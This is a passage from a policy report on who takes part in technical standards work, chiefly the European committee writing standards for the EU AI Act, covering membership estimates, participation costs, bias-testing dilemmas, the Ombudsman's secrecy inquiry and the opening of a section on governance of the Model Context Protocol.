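The IETF waives the fee for remote participation for anyone who asks. An advocacy group can attend all three meetings a year remotely without paying the IETF anything, although it will miss the informal conversations on site. It still has to pay someone to take part, and regular participants spend a median of six hours a week on IETF work. A company can count that time as part of product development.

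### What W3C counts

W3C does not collect data about participants, to protect their privacy, so nobody can calculate from its records how many women or Africans write web standards. It reports only on its governing bodies. W3C (2026) lists the members of its Advisory Board, its elected board of directors and its Technical Architecture Group, which reviews the design of web standards. Women hold seven of the 32 seats on these bodies in 2026, but make up 55% of W3C's management team.

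North Americans held all nine seats on the W3C's Advisory Board in 1998. They now hold three of 11, and Europe and the Asia-Pacific region hold four each. The W3C's Technical Architecture Group had no women until 2011.

These bodies matter for values review because the architecture group helps maintain the privacy questionnaire, but their members are a small fraction of the people who write specifications. W3C also offers help with travel to its main annual meeting for participants from under-represented groups who could not otherwise come, according to its *Diversity report 2026* (2026).

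### Africa, Asia and Latin America

About a fifth of the IETF's survey respondents come from outside Europe and North America, and half of those are from Asia, where most of the world's people live. Africa and Latin America each account for about 3% of all respondents. At W3C, people from North America, Europe or the Asia-Pacific region hold all 32 seats on the three bodies. Nobody from Africa or Latin America has held a seat in any year since the figures began.

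A participant's region is an imperfect guide to whose interests they represent. An engineer in Nairobi may work for an American cloud company, and an advocate in London may speak for dissidents in Iran. But people who live with unreliable connections or frequent shutdowns know things about a protocol's effects that others have to guess at, and few such people take part in the IETF.

JTC 21 is European by design, though its plenary meeting in May 2025 admitted observers from Canada and Japan, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In April that year, the committee's inclusiveness group and the AI Standards Hub invited selected civil society representatives from around the world to comment on the draft standard for risk management at an online workshop, a much smaller role than committee membership.

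ISO and IEC's joint AI committee, SC 42, is the more natural place for the rest of the world to take part, because each member country has a vote. It met in Delhi in April 2025 and planned to meet in Sydney that October, but we can't tell from these locations how many experts from poorer countries can attend. Members seem to think that joining is too hard. ETUC reported in September 2025 that, after a Canadian proposal to make participation easier, SC 42 surveyed its members on how they bring in new experts.

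### Two counts of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish lists of the people who write the standards for the EU's AI Act, and their code of conduct tells participants not to reveal each other's identity or affiliation. Even the committee's internal list shows only which national body appointed each expert. Outsiders therefore have to estimate who takes part.

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, made the first attempt to identify JTC 21's members. For its report *Bias baked in*, it searched LinkedIn for mentions of the committee and added people whom others had named as members, finding 143 in total. Two months later, JTC 21's inclusiveness group sent the experts a questionnaire. The European Commission cited the results in its reply to the European Ombudsman, who had opened an inquiry into secrecy in AI standards.

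| | Corporate Europe Observatory, January 2025 | JTC 21 questionnaire, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the count | 143 whom LinkedIn and other online sources linked to the committee | Experts who chose to answer |
| Companies | 54 (38%) | No separate figure from the Commission |
| Consultancies | 24 (17%) | No separate figure from the Commission |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 (16%) | No separate figure from the Commission |
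| Civil society | 13 (9%) | No separate figure from the Commission |
| Everyone else | 29 (20%) | No separate figure from the Commission |
| Civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together | Between 25% and 45%, depending on the 29 | More than half |

The counts seem to conflict. In January the Commission itself had told the Observatory that industry still made up the majority of participants, and a committee is unlikely to have changed that much in two months. Three differences in method could explain the gap.

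The simplest explanation is a difference in how consultants were categorised. The Observatory grouped them with companies because companies often pay them and consultants do not have to declare their clients. A self-employed consultant might reasonably tick "independent" on a questionnaire. If all 29 people in the last group belong to public authorities or similar bodies, the Observatory's non-industry total is 65. If seven of the 24 consultants then called themselves independent, that total would rise to 72 of 143, just over half, with no change in the committee's membership.

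The samples also differ. The Commission told the Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved, so the LinkedIn search missed over a quarter of them. There is some reason to expect bias in who mentions the committee online, though the Observatory saw none. A consultant can win clients by advertising a seat on it, while a civil servant gains little. An employee of a large company, however, may have orders to keep quiet. The Observatory also could not confirm every person's membership, but several sources told it that the list looked accurate.

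Different response rates could produce the same reversal by themselves. Suppose the committee has 200 experts, and 110 of them (55%) work for companies or consultancies. If 40% of them and 60% of the others answer the questionnaire, the results will include 44 people from industry and 54 from elsewhere, so industry will appear to be in the minority, at 45%. Experts from civil society may well have been keener to answer because the questions came from a group set up to promote inclusiveness and chaired by a trade union representative, but this is a guess.

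The response rate would help to test it, but neither the Commission's reply nor ETUC's newsletters of June and September 2025 give the figure. JTC 21 circulated the results in August 2025 on an internal CEN and CENELEC platform. In its September newsletter, ETUC promised a synthesis in the following edition. A useful synthesis would state how many people received the questionnaire and how many answered, and would report consultants separately.

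Until those figures are available, the safest estimate is that companies and their consultants supply about half of JTC 21's experts. Civil society's share is much less certain because the "more than half" figure combines it with three other groups, and could be accurate even if the committee had many professors and officials but no consumer advocates.

Some industry participation is also desirable. The Commission argues that the work needs technical knowledge and that companies will be the main users of the standards. An advocate who wants a testable rule on bias, for example, needs to work with someone who has tested a system for bias. It is less clear whether other participants can outvote or out-argue the companies when the companies' interests differ from the public's.

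### Who casts the votes

In JTC 21's working groups, experts speak for themselves or their employers, but the national standards bodies hold the votes. The Observatory looked at three national AI committees that publish their members:

- In France, companies make up more than half the committee, academics and researchers 18%, and civil society 4%.
- In the UK, whose standards body still takes part in CEN and CENELEC after Brexit, over half of the 89 members come from industry and two from civil society.
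- In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members come from industry, and the list includes more branches of Philips than civil society organisations.

Three countries are a small sample, and countries that publish their lists may be better than average. They still show why the overall count of JTC 21 experts can mislead. Industry may have a majority in the committees that decide how a country votes, even if the questionnaire is accurate about the working groups.

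A multinational can also join several national committees if it has an office in each country. One expert told the Observatory that they had heard people from seven countries voice very similar opinions, then realised that "they all have the same line manager." Microsoft officers regularly head at least three national delegations. This gives the company's employees considerable influence over how the national committees form their positions and how forcefully the delegations defend them. It does not give Microsoft three votes, because a head of delegation has to present the position that the national committee agreed.

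Many people on the lists do little. An officer in one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. A single well-prepared advocate could therefore have more influence than a 4% share suggests, and so could a single well-prepared lobbyist.

National governments could make it easier for outsiders to take part in national standards work, but many lack even an office or contact person to help them. The European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024) found that eight of the 14 member states surveyed had none for small firms, societal groups or academics.

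### Four organisations with EU funding

EU law gives four kinds of interest a recognised role in European standards work, and the Commission pays one organisation to represent each. The grants cover standards of every kind, from toys to lifts, and AI is only a small part of that work.

| Organisation | Interest | Average EU grant per year | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
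| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group and co-chairs the inclusiveness group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness group and joins several working groups |

The total is about €4.2 million a year. Nearly 40% of it goes to SBS, which represents small businesses. Small firms have good reason to resist rules that only a multinational can afford to follow, but they may also want weak requirements on testing and documentation. Counting SBS as civil society would therefore overstate the funding for public-interest representation.

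The posts are worth having because the leader of a working group runs its meetings and judges when it has reached consensus. The SBS group is writing some of the most important standards for the AI Act. The inclusiveness group has less power over the text of any standard, but it publishes the newsletter. The newsletter had just over 100 subscribers in July 2024, according to CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024), and about 500 by the time of the Commission's reply.

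ANEC also has a small grant from a private foundation, the European AI & Society Fund, to train a taskforce of nine consumer specialists from eight countries to join their national committees. This seems a sensible use of the money, because the national committees control the votes and civil society is weakest there.

None of the four organisations focuses mainly on privacy, children's rights or discrimination. Groups that do, such as the children's rights organisation 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies, have to join by another route. Both are now active in JTC 21.

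### From a seat to a change in the text

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) describes how hard it can be to take part in AI standards work. The institute, a British research organisation, interviewed experts in JTC 21 and held a workshop for civil society groups. It interviewed few experts, partly because the committee's secrecy made them hard to find, and many workshop participants knew little about standards. The findings are best read as a list of obstacles, with no measure of how common each one is.

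Some groups could not join JTC 21. To become a liaison organisation with CEN and CENELEC, a group needed member organisations or businesses in at least four countries. Fewer than a quarter of the workshop participants who had relevant expertise but no place in JTC 21 met that condition. To become one of the four funded organisations, a group needed mandates from organisations in at least two-thirds of EU member states, and none of the participants had them. Access has improved a little since. In 2023 the interviewees could name only one liaison organisation in JTC 21, a group that specialises in auditing AI, but in 2025 several liaison organisations reported to the plenary.

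Groups that gained a place in standards work had to attend regularly to keep their influence. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represented ETUC, said that other experts ignore people who arrive late in the process, because influence depends on a reputation built early. ANEC's Chiara Giovannini described national consumer groups that missed meetings and lost their good standing under their standards body's rules, after which the body disregarded their contributions. A trade union with one AI specialist usually can't send a substitute who has read the file, as a company can.

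The funded organisations still have no vote. ECOS reports that they can now submit a formal opinion when a European draft goes to enquiry or to its final vote, which puts their disagreement on record. They have no such right at ISO and IEC, where a committee's national members vote on each request for liaison status, with no deadline for an answer. Some committees have turned down ECOS, ETUC and SBS. If a European committee processes a standard that ISO is leading, the four organisations can send comments but cannot attend the ISO meeting that decides what to do with those comments.

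Giovannini gave two examples of participants in standards work losing an argument. In work on an international standard for the surface temperature of household appliances, ANEC brought evidence from burns specialists that the existing limits were unsafe. The companies preferred the existing limits, in her view because safer materials would cost more. In the other case, five large lift manufacturers dominated the group drafting a European standard for lift buttons, and the group chose a colour contrast too low for people with poor sight.

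The case of the lift standard ended differently. The advocates failed to get the result they wanted from the committee, but they got it from the Commission, which refused to cite the standard in the Official Journal because it did not meet accessibility requirements. Without that citation, the standard carried no presumption of conformity. The advocates' arguments during the drafting may have helped the Commission see the fault, but the interview does not establish that.

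Small changes are normal for everyone who works on a standard. After commenting on a 60-page standard, Saint-Aubin found ETUC's suggestions in a single footnote. Giovannini recalled that six years of work on another standard changed one line. David Filip, a technical expert in the same committee, said that even engineers from industry are lucky to see one to three lines of theirs in the final text, so these small changes don't prove that industry ignores outsiders. One line can also matter a great deal if it turns a "may" into a "must", so the number of lines is a poor measure of anyone's influence.

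Lack of interest was also a problem. Giovannini asked a coalition of 15 AI policy organisations how to reword some ambiguous requirements and received no reply. Money would not have solved this unless it also gave those organisations a reason to put standards ahead of other work.

### A budget for one standard

A small digital rights group without liaison status could follow a JTC 21 standard from first draft to publication by joining its national standards body and asking for a place on the AI committee. People interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute said that a standard takes two to five years, closer to five in new fields such as AI, and that each one requires two to ten hours a month for meetings, reading and comments. The work takes up to ten hours a month in the late stage, when the working group goes through everyone's comments.

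The other inputs below are assumptions, chosen to be modest:

- The standard takes five years. The group spends four hours a month on it for the first three years and ten hours a month for the last two.
- Its employee needs 60 hours to learn the procedures, and two hours a month to consult colleagues, lawyers and the people the standard would affect.
- The employee goes to one plenary a year. Those in Stavanger and Copenhagen in 2025 were each planned for four days, and travel takes a fifth.
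- An hour costs €50, including taxes and office costs. Travel and hotels cost €1,200 a trip.
- The national body charges €1,000 a year. Fees differ between countries, so this is the least certain figure.

| Item | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings, reading and comments | 384 | €19,200 |
| Learning the procedures | 60 | €3,000 |
| Consulting others | 120 | €6,000 |
| Time at five plenaries | 200 | €10,000 |
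| Travel and hotels | | €6,000 |
| National body's fees | | €5,000 |
| **Total** | **764** | **€49,200** |

The total is just under €10,000 a year, and staff time accounts for 78% of it. If the group skipped the plenaries and its national body charged nothing, the cost would fall to €28,200. If every month took ten hours, it would rise to €60,000. Waiving fees would remove only about a tenth of the cost.

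Following a second standard costs less than following the first, because the group has already paid for the training, the trips and the membership. On the same assumptions, following six standards would take about 3,300 hours over five years, or about 40% of one full-time job, and cost roughly €175,000. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought an organisation would probably need more than one full-time expert to participate actively in all the AI standards relevant to its mission. This budget would therefore probably give a group time to follow the work and comment on it, but not to draft much text or win over other countries' committees.

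For a similar effort at the IETF, attending six meetings online over two years would cost $1,620 at the early registration rate, or nothing with a fee waiver. An employee who put in six hours a week, as a regular participant does, would spend 624 hours, worth €31,200 at the same €50 an hour. One draft should take less time, since the six hours cover everything a person does at the IETF. Open participation and free attendance would still save the group little, because most of its costs were for staff time.

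€49,200 is little for a large company to pay for a say in a rule that will govern its products, and as ECOS points out, the company can earn the money back in the market. An advocacy group has nothing to sell, so it must find a funder. A three-year grant would cover the quiet period but run out just as the working group began to settle the comments.

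## Fundamental rights in the European standards for the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires companies to control the risks that some AI systems pose to fundamental rights, the rights in the EU's Charter, such as privacy, non-discrimination and a fair trial. JTC 21 is writing the detailed rules for this, so an advocacy group that spends €49,200 following one of its standards is trying to influence something much closer to law than an RFC. Participants in the IETF argued about whether to consider human rights at all. The AI Act has settled that question for JTC 21, where people now argue about whether a committee can turn rights into requirements that a company can test, and how much of the committee's work the public should see.

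### From the Act to the Official Journal

Most of these standards concern "high-risk" systems, such as AI that ranks job applicants, assesses people for loans or helps the police. The European Commission described the route from the law to a usable standard in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Act sets requirements for high-risk systems and for their providers, the companies that develop them and put them on the market.
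2. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request, which lists the standards it needs.
3. JTC 21 drafts the standards. Commission officials attend as observers, without a vote.
4. The draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone may comment through a national standards body, and the national bodies vote.
5. The Commission compares the finished standard with the law and the request. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, which creates the presumption of conformity.
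6. The European Parliament or a member state can still object formally. The Commission then keeps, restricts or withdraws the citation.

The Commission made its first request for standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the EU adopted the Act, so the request covered the technical areas in the Commission's own proposal. The Commission recalled this in 2025, when it replaced the request with one that follows the requirements in the final law.

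In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to ensure that the standards help minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of September 2025, the two organisations must therefore make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. They have to decide how companies should design and use high-risk systems so that people's rights are sufficiently protected.

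The 2025 request also requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months, including on how they helped small firms and societal groups to take part. These duties give the Commission information and a reason to complain, but they don't set a minimum number of civil society experts for a working group, or a consequence if nobody with knowledge of rights attends.

JTC 21's own stated scope, which iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* reproduces, is to write standards that primarily support EU "legislation, policies, principles, and values". A JTC 21 chair would therefore find it hard to rule, as an IETF chair might, that discrimination is a question for legislators. Legislators have already answered that question and left the details to the committee.

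### Why the international standard was not enough

JTC 21 could have saved a lot of time by adopting an existing standard. Under its scope, it must consider adopting international standards, and in 2023 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI in an organisation. The obvious use for ISO/IEC 42001 was to support Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Such a system is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring a product and for dealing with faults.

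The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for Article 17. It found "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in their concepts of risk and the purposes of their management systems.

ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, and that effect can be good or bad. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and Article 9 specifies harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

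Suppose a bank uses AI to assess loan applications, and the system wrongly rejects one applicant in 200 because it misreads foreign employment records. The rejected applicants never learn the reason, so few complain, and the bank loses almost no business. A manager who ranks risks by their effect on the bank's objectives could reasonably place this below a possible software outage. Under the Act, the manager has to start with the harm to the applicants, who may have suffered discrimination whether or not the bank notices a financial loss.

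ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their AI affects individuals and society, but a company can follow the standard while setting its own objectives and deciding how much those effects should count. That may be sensible for a voluntary management programme, but it is a weak basis for presuming that a company complies with a law written to protect other people from that company.

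The finding is some of the best evidence that a values review can change what happens in JTC 21. The Commission reviewed an existing standard against a legal commitment, found a fault in its central concept and prevented it from gaining legal effect. The committee then had to write its own standard. No reviewer at the IETF had comparable power over the verification code extension, and W3C's reviewers could not have stopped browser makers from shipping the battery feature.

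### The quality management standard

JTC 21's replacement is EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls the first published standard in support of the Act. It covers how organisations in any sector that provide AI systems should set up, run and maintain a quality management system. The committee had a draft by October 2025. That draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), defines terms from the AI Act separately from the usual vocabulary of management systems. The Commission cited the final version in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

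The consumer organisation ANEC worked on the standard from the beginning. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC says the standard turns legal requirements into practical, verifiable processes, and expects it to give consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI.

The word "processes" matters because an auditor can check that the bank has a procedure for investigating complaints, that a named person is responsible for it and that staff followed it last month, all without finding out whether the bank's system discriminates. Good procedures make it more likely that somebody will find the misread employment records, but they don't determine how many wrong rejections are too many. Similarly, the presumption of conformity that comes with EN 18286 covers the duty to have a quality management system and doesn't certify the AI itself.

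| Subject | Main article of the Act | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | 17 | Published in 2026, cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 |
| Bias (prEN 18283) | 10 | Draft, opened for public comment in October 2026 |
| Risk management | 9 | Not yet cited when EN 18286 became the first |

### Deciding which risks to rights are acceptable

The working group that wrote EN 18286 is also responsible for the standard on risk management. Article 9 of the Act requires a provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them until the remaining risk is "acceptable", and test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance.

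Engineers have long used this method for physical products. A maker of electric heaters can estimate how often a child will touch the casing and how severe the burn will be at a given temperature. People may disagree about the temperature limit, as ANEC and the appliance companies did, but they agree on what the injury is.

The estimate is much harder for rights. A system that helps the police choose whom to question might lead them to stop 50 innocent people a year. The company can count the stops, but to rate their severity it has to compare a few minutes' delay with the humiliation of someone the police have stopped five times. It must also decide whether 50 stops spread across a city are as serious as 50 stops in one immigrant neighbourhood. Multiplying probability by severity gives the same result for both unless somebody accounts for the difference.

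A standard could still help by requiring the provider to list the groups most likely to suffer, consult some of their members, and record who judged the remaining risk acceptable and why. That would give a regulator or a court something to examine. But if the standard left the judgement entirely to the provider, the company that profits from selling the system would decide how much harm other people should put up with.

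### Can a test show that a system is fair?

The same difficulty is easier to see in the bias standard, prEN 18283, because bias can be measured in several well-known ways. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, writes that the standard will help determine how companies test for bias and what counts as fair under Article 10 of the Act. She argues that limited transparency and oversight leave companies with considerable power to define fairness.

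Her example is Facebook's delivery of job adverts, which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled discriminatory in February 2025. France's equality regulator reached the same conclusion in October. Both decisions followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which found a large gender gap in who saw the adverts.

A made-up case shows why a measurement doesn't settle such a dispute. Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women in a town use a social network, and a garage advertises there for a mechanic. The network shows the advert to 900 of the town's 1,000 qualified male mechanics and 90 of its 100 qualified female mechanics, and to nobody else.

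| Test | Men who see the advert | Women who see it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare all users | 9% | 0.9% | Men are ten times as likely to see it |
| Compare qualified mechanics | 90% | 90% | No difference |

Both tests give the same numbers whoever runs them, but a company could pass one and fail the other. The second looks fairer to the garage, but if women seldom train as mechanics partly because nobody shows them such jobs, it takes the existing pattern as given and helps to continue it. Under EU equality law, a practice that puts one sex at a disadvantage can still be lawful if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. A judge has to look at the reasons for the practice and the alternatives to it, which neither percentage measures.

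People who doubt that standards can protect rights have a strong argument. Whether a difference in treatment is discrimination often depends on the reason for it, whereas a hot heater can burn a child whatever the reason it is hot. A company needs its test result before it sells an AI system, when many of the relevant facts don't yet exist.

The case for standards is that without them there is often no test at all. Before Global Witness investigated, people who were never shown an advert could not know they had missed it. A standard that required companies to measure differences between groups, keep the results and explain large gaps would uncover many problems that would otherwise never reach a court. Some protections are also easy to test. An examiner can check whether a human operator can stop a system, or whether the records are complete enough to reconstruct a decision.

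The European Commission plans to judge the finished standards with a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Several of its criteria bear on this dispute:

- The text should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- Tests should be reproducible, and should show compliance with the law in an objectively verifiable way.
- The standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements.
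- Requirements should apply to the design and properties of the product, and not to a company's competence or resources.

The first and third criteria are hard to satisfy together in a bias standard. If JTC 21 requires a comparison of all users, it has arguably interpreted what the law means by bias, but if it lets each company choose a comparison, that choice can determine the result. The last criterion suits a product such as a toy better than a quality management system, which consists largely of a company's own arrangements. The Commission presumably read this criterion loosely when it cited EN 18286, since Article 17 requires such arrangements.

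The most defensible solution is probably for the standard to specify the measurements and require companies to explain the results, and for legislators, regulators and courts to set the limits. This approach resembles the considerations sections in RFCs, and is similarly weak if nobody with authority reads what companies write. Unlike with an RFC, however, an authority that enforces the Act can demand the documents and act on them. A company that follows the standard could still face a claim under equality law, which applies separately.

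### Who checks the drafts for the Commission

In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the standards for the Act while they were still drafts, using the same checklist. The main problems they found were the level of detail in the technical requirements, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission says the review helped JTC 21's experts see the gaps and understand what it expected of them.

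This was an early values review of the kind Badii wanted at ICANN, and it carried more force because the reviewer can later refuse the standard. It is less clear how much of the review concerned values. None of the main problems the Commission lists is specifically about rights, though too little detail can easily be a rights problem. For example, a requirement to "consider" bias protects nobody if the standard doesn't specify what to measure.

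For its final review, the Commission named expertise in AI and standardisation, with support from its research centre, but not expertise in fundamental rights. CEN and CENELEC made an agreement with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights in January 2026 that could help fill that gap. The agency advises EU institutions and member states on the Charter, so its staff could tell a working group that a proposed test conflicts with how courts understand discrimination. They could not make the group change the test, because the national bodies hold the votes. The agency's help will matter more for drafts still open, such as the one on bias, than for EN 18286, which was already a full draft three months before the agreement.

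### Shortcuts and a postponement

JTC 21 was badly behind schedule by 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, and companies would have had to comply without any harmonised standard. The Commission urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with the delay. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, but did not then plan to write "common specifications", its own substitute for missing or inadequate standards.

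CEN and CENELEC's Technical Board, which oversees their whole programme, responded with measures to help the committee. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a decision of 30 September dealt with proposals for new AI standards that met market needs but would compete for the experts' time. In October the organisations went further, giving a small drafting group the job of finishing the most delayed texts and allowing a standard that passed its enquiry vote to be published without the usual second vote.

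The measures to speed up the work put outsiders at a disadvantage. Normally the committee revises a draft after the public enquiry, and the national bodies then vote on the revised text. Without that vote, people outside the committee may have no final check on changes made in response to the enquiry. Skipping the vote also removes one of the two stages at which the four EU-funded organisations can submit a formal opinion. A small drafting group favours experts who can put other work aside at short notice, which is easier for employees of large companies.

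The defence of the small drafting group and the missing vote is that delay harms people too. If the law applies without standards, small companies have to guess what it requires, and regulators have less to measure them against. One national officer estimated that a handful of people already did most of the writing, and the drafting group's texts were supposed to go back to the working groups. The small group seems easier to justify than the missing vote, because participants can still correct its mistakes if they can review the text properly afterwards.

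In the end the EU moved the deadline as well. The Parliament adopted its position on an amending law on 16 June 2026 and the Council approved it on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026). Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that this law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gives providers of stand-alone high-risk systems 16 more months, until 2 December 2027. AI in products covered by other EU safety laws has until August 2028, when the Act takes full effect, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) also notes. The duties on risk management, data and human oversight did not change. Rules requiring companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned.

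The original deadline would have passed ten weeks before the Commission cited its first standard. EN 18286 took about a year to go from its October 2025 draft to the Official Journal. If the bias standard moves at the same pace from its October 2026 enquiry, the Commission will cite it around October 2027, only a month or two before the new deadline for companies to comply. A company that started work only then would struggle to change how it collects training data in time.

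The postponement is therefore good for the quality of the standards, since JTC 21 has less reason to settle for a vague text. The delay disadvantages job applicants and others whom high-risk systems assess in the meantime. Data protection and equality law still protect them, but they must wait longer for the Act's requirement that companies look for these harms in advance.

### The complaint about secrecy

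After its LinkedIn search, Corporate Europe Observatory officially asked the Commission in May 2025 for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk and quality management. On the same day it sent the Commission a paper by an outside lawyer, who argued that the rule of law requires standardisation to be transparent and open to participation.

The Observatory complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, make consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests. It based these demands on the Commission's rules for its own expert groups, which advise on policy. In August the Commission replied to the request for documents that it did not hold them, and the Observatory did not ask it to reconsider.

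The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 as case 1974/2025/MIK. The Commission had told the Observatory that it was not responsible for what the standards organisations produced or how they produced it. Anjinho thought this hard to reconcile with two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued a supplier over crushed rock that had damaged a building. The dispute involved a harmonised standard, and the Court of Justice held that such a standard is part of EU law even though a private organisation wrote it. The Court relied partly on the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the drafting and its check of the final text. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Commission had refused to give two non-profit organisations free copies of harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. The Court held that there is an overriding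 public interest in access to such standards because they are part of EU law.

Together the rulings gave the Observatory a good argument. If a standard is law, the public should be able to see who is writing it, as it can with a bill in parliament. And if the private process is acceptable because the Commission monitors it, the Commission can't deny responsibility for it.

### The Commission's defence

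The European Commission replied in February 2026 that the Observatory had quoted its original answer incompletely, leaving out the Commission's power to endorse or reject finished standards. It accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the unit that supervises the Act's implementation. But it maintained that CEN and CENELEC were responsible for the technical content, and that it could not interfere with the substance so long as a standard followed the correct procedure and met the law's requirements.

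Its argument against opening the drafts runs as follows:

1. The Court ordered disclosure because harmonised standards have legal effects.
2. A standard has those effects only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.
3. Drafts, minutes and agendas are therefore not part of EU law, and the Court's reason for disclosing standards does not apply to them.
4. Releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.
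5. EU rules on access to documents therefore require the Commission to refuse.

The first two steps are a fair reading of the ruling, but the third is weaker than the Commission made it sound. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, points out that the Court took no position on documents from the drafting process. The public could have a strong interest in those documents for another reason, for instance because the important choices have already been made by the time the standard becomes law.

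The commercial argument is also stronger for some documents than for others. CEN might well sell fewer copies of a standard if it gave away a nearly finished draft. Publishing meeting agendas or the employers of those who attended seems less likely to reduce sales.

The Commission replied that members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. A similar rule in JTC 21 would exclude every company that sells AI, and with them much of the technical knowledge the work needs. This is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest, but the Observatory's more modest demand was that people disclose whom they work for, which a company's engineer could do while continuing to take part. The Commission said only that publishing the composition of the standards groups might affect CEN and CENELEC's business model, and that somebody would have to assess this.

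It also relied on the public enquiry and on the right of member states and the Parliament to object. These protect against a bad result, but they are less useful to someone who wants to know why a working group rejected an alternative, because the enquiry shows only the draft the group chose.

### The Ombudsman's decision

In April 2026, Anjinho thanked the Commission for a detailed reply but thought it had not dealt with transparency. She asked for a meeting to find out whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards organisations.

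The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In the official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission has taken concrete steps to keep the standards organisations accountable, reviews the substance of standards meaningfully before approving them, and is working to bring in more of civil society. She also stressed that transparency matters in every procedure for designing measures that will be key to carrying out EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use its means to make the organisations more open, and added a series of suggestions.

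The European Ombudsman's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), had a more critical headline. Both versions are accurate, but the Observatory did not get the finding of maladministration that would have put most pressure on the Commission. The Ombudsman cannot force an EU institution to act even after such a finding, but an institution can ignore a suggestion more easily than a finding against it.

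Her conclusion about substantive review seems reasonable. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for a good reason and went through every draft in 2025, which is more scrutiny than most standards get. But a competent official review does not replace public access. Commission officials can tell whether a bias test fits their own understanding of Article 10, but an equality body or a group of rejected job applicants might notice something the officials missed.

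By the Commission's own account of the *Public.Resource.Org* ruling, it must disclose the text of EN 18286 on request now that it has cited the standard, but the discussions that produced the text remain closed. Anyone can look up what became of Grover's objections to the verification code at the IETF, whereas someone who wants to know why one comparison is preferred to another in the bias standard will have to find a participant willing to talk.

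## Safety and rights review in standards for AI agents and AI management

JTC 21 keeps its discussions closed, but anyone can read the proposals behind the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and their authors' reasons for them. MCP is an agent protocol, which specifies how AI agents connect to tools, data or other agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for someone, such as searching a database or booking an appointment.

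Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024. According to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*, it has become the de facto standard for connecting agents to business tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the kits that developers use to build with MCP. Many of these downloads are probably automated, so the figure is a poor measure of the number of users.

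Suppose a patient asks an AI assistant to book a test at a sexual health clinic that runs an MCP server:

1. The assistant's app asks the clinic's server which tools it offers.
2. The server returns a list, with a name, a description and the required inputs for each tool.
3. The AI model chooses the booking tool and fills in a branch and a date.
4. The app may ask the patient to confirm, then sends the request.
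5. The server makes the booking and returns the result, which the app passes to the model.

### Who decides what goes into MCP

MCP now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and its legal home is a Linux Foundation company. Control of the MCP text is much more concentrated than at the IETF. Under MCP's governance rules, two lead maintainers can veto any decision and appoint or remove the core maintainers, who numbered seven in May 2026. The lead maintainers are also expected to explain their reasoning publicly.

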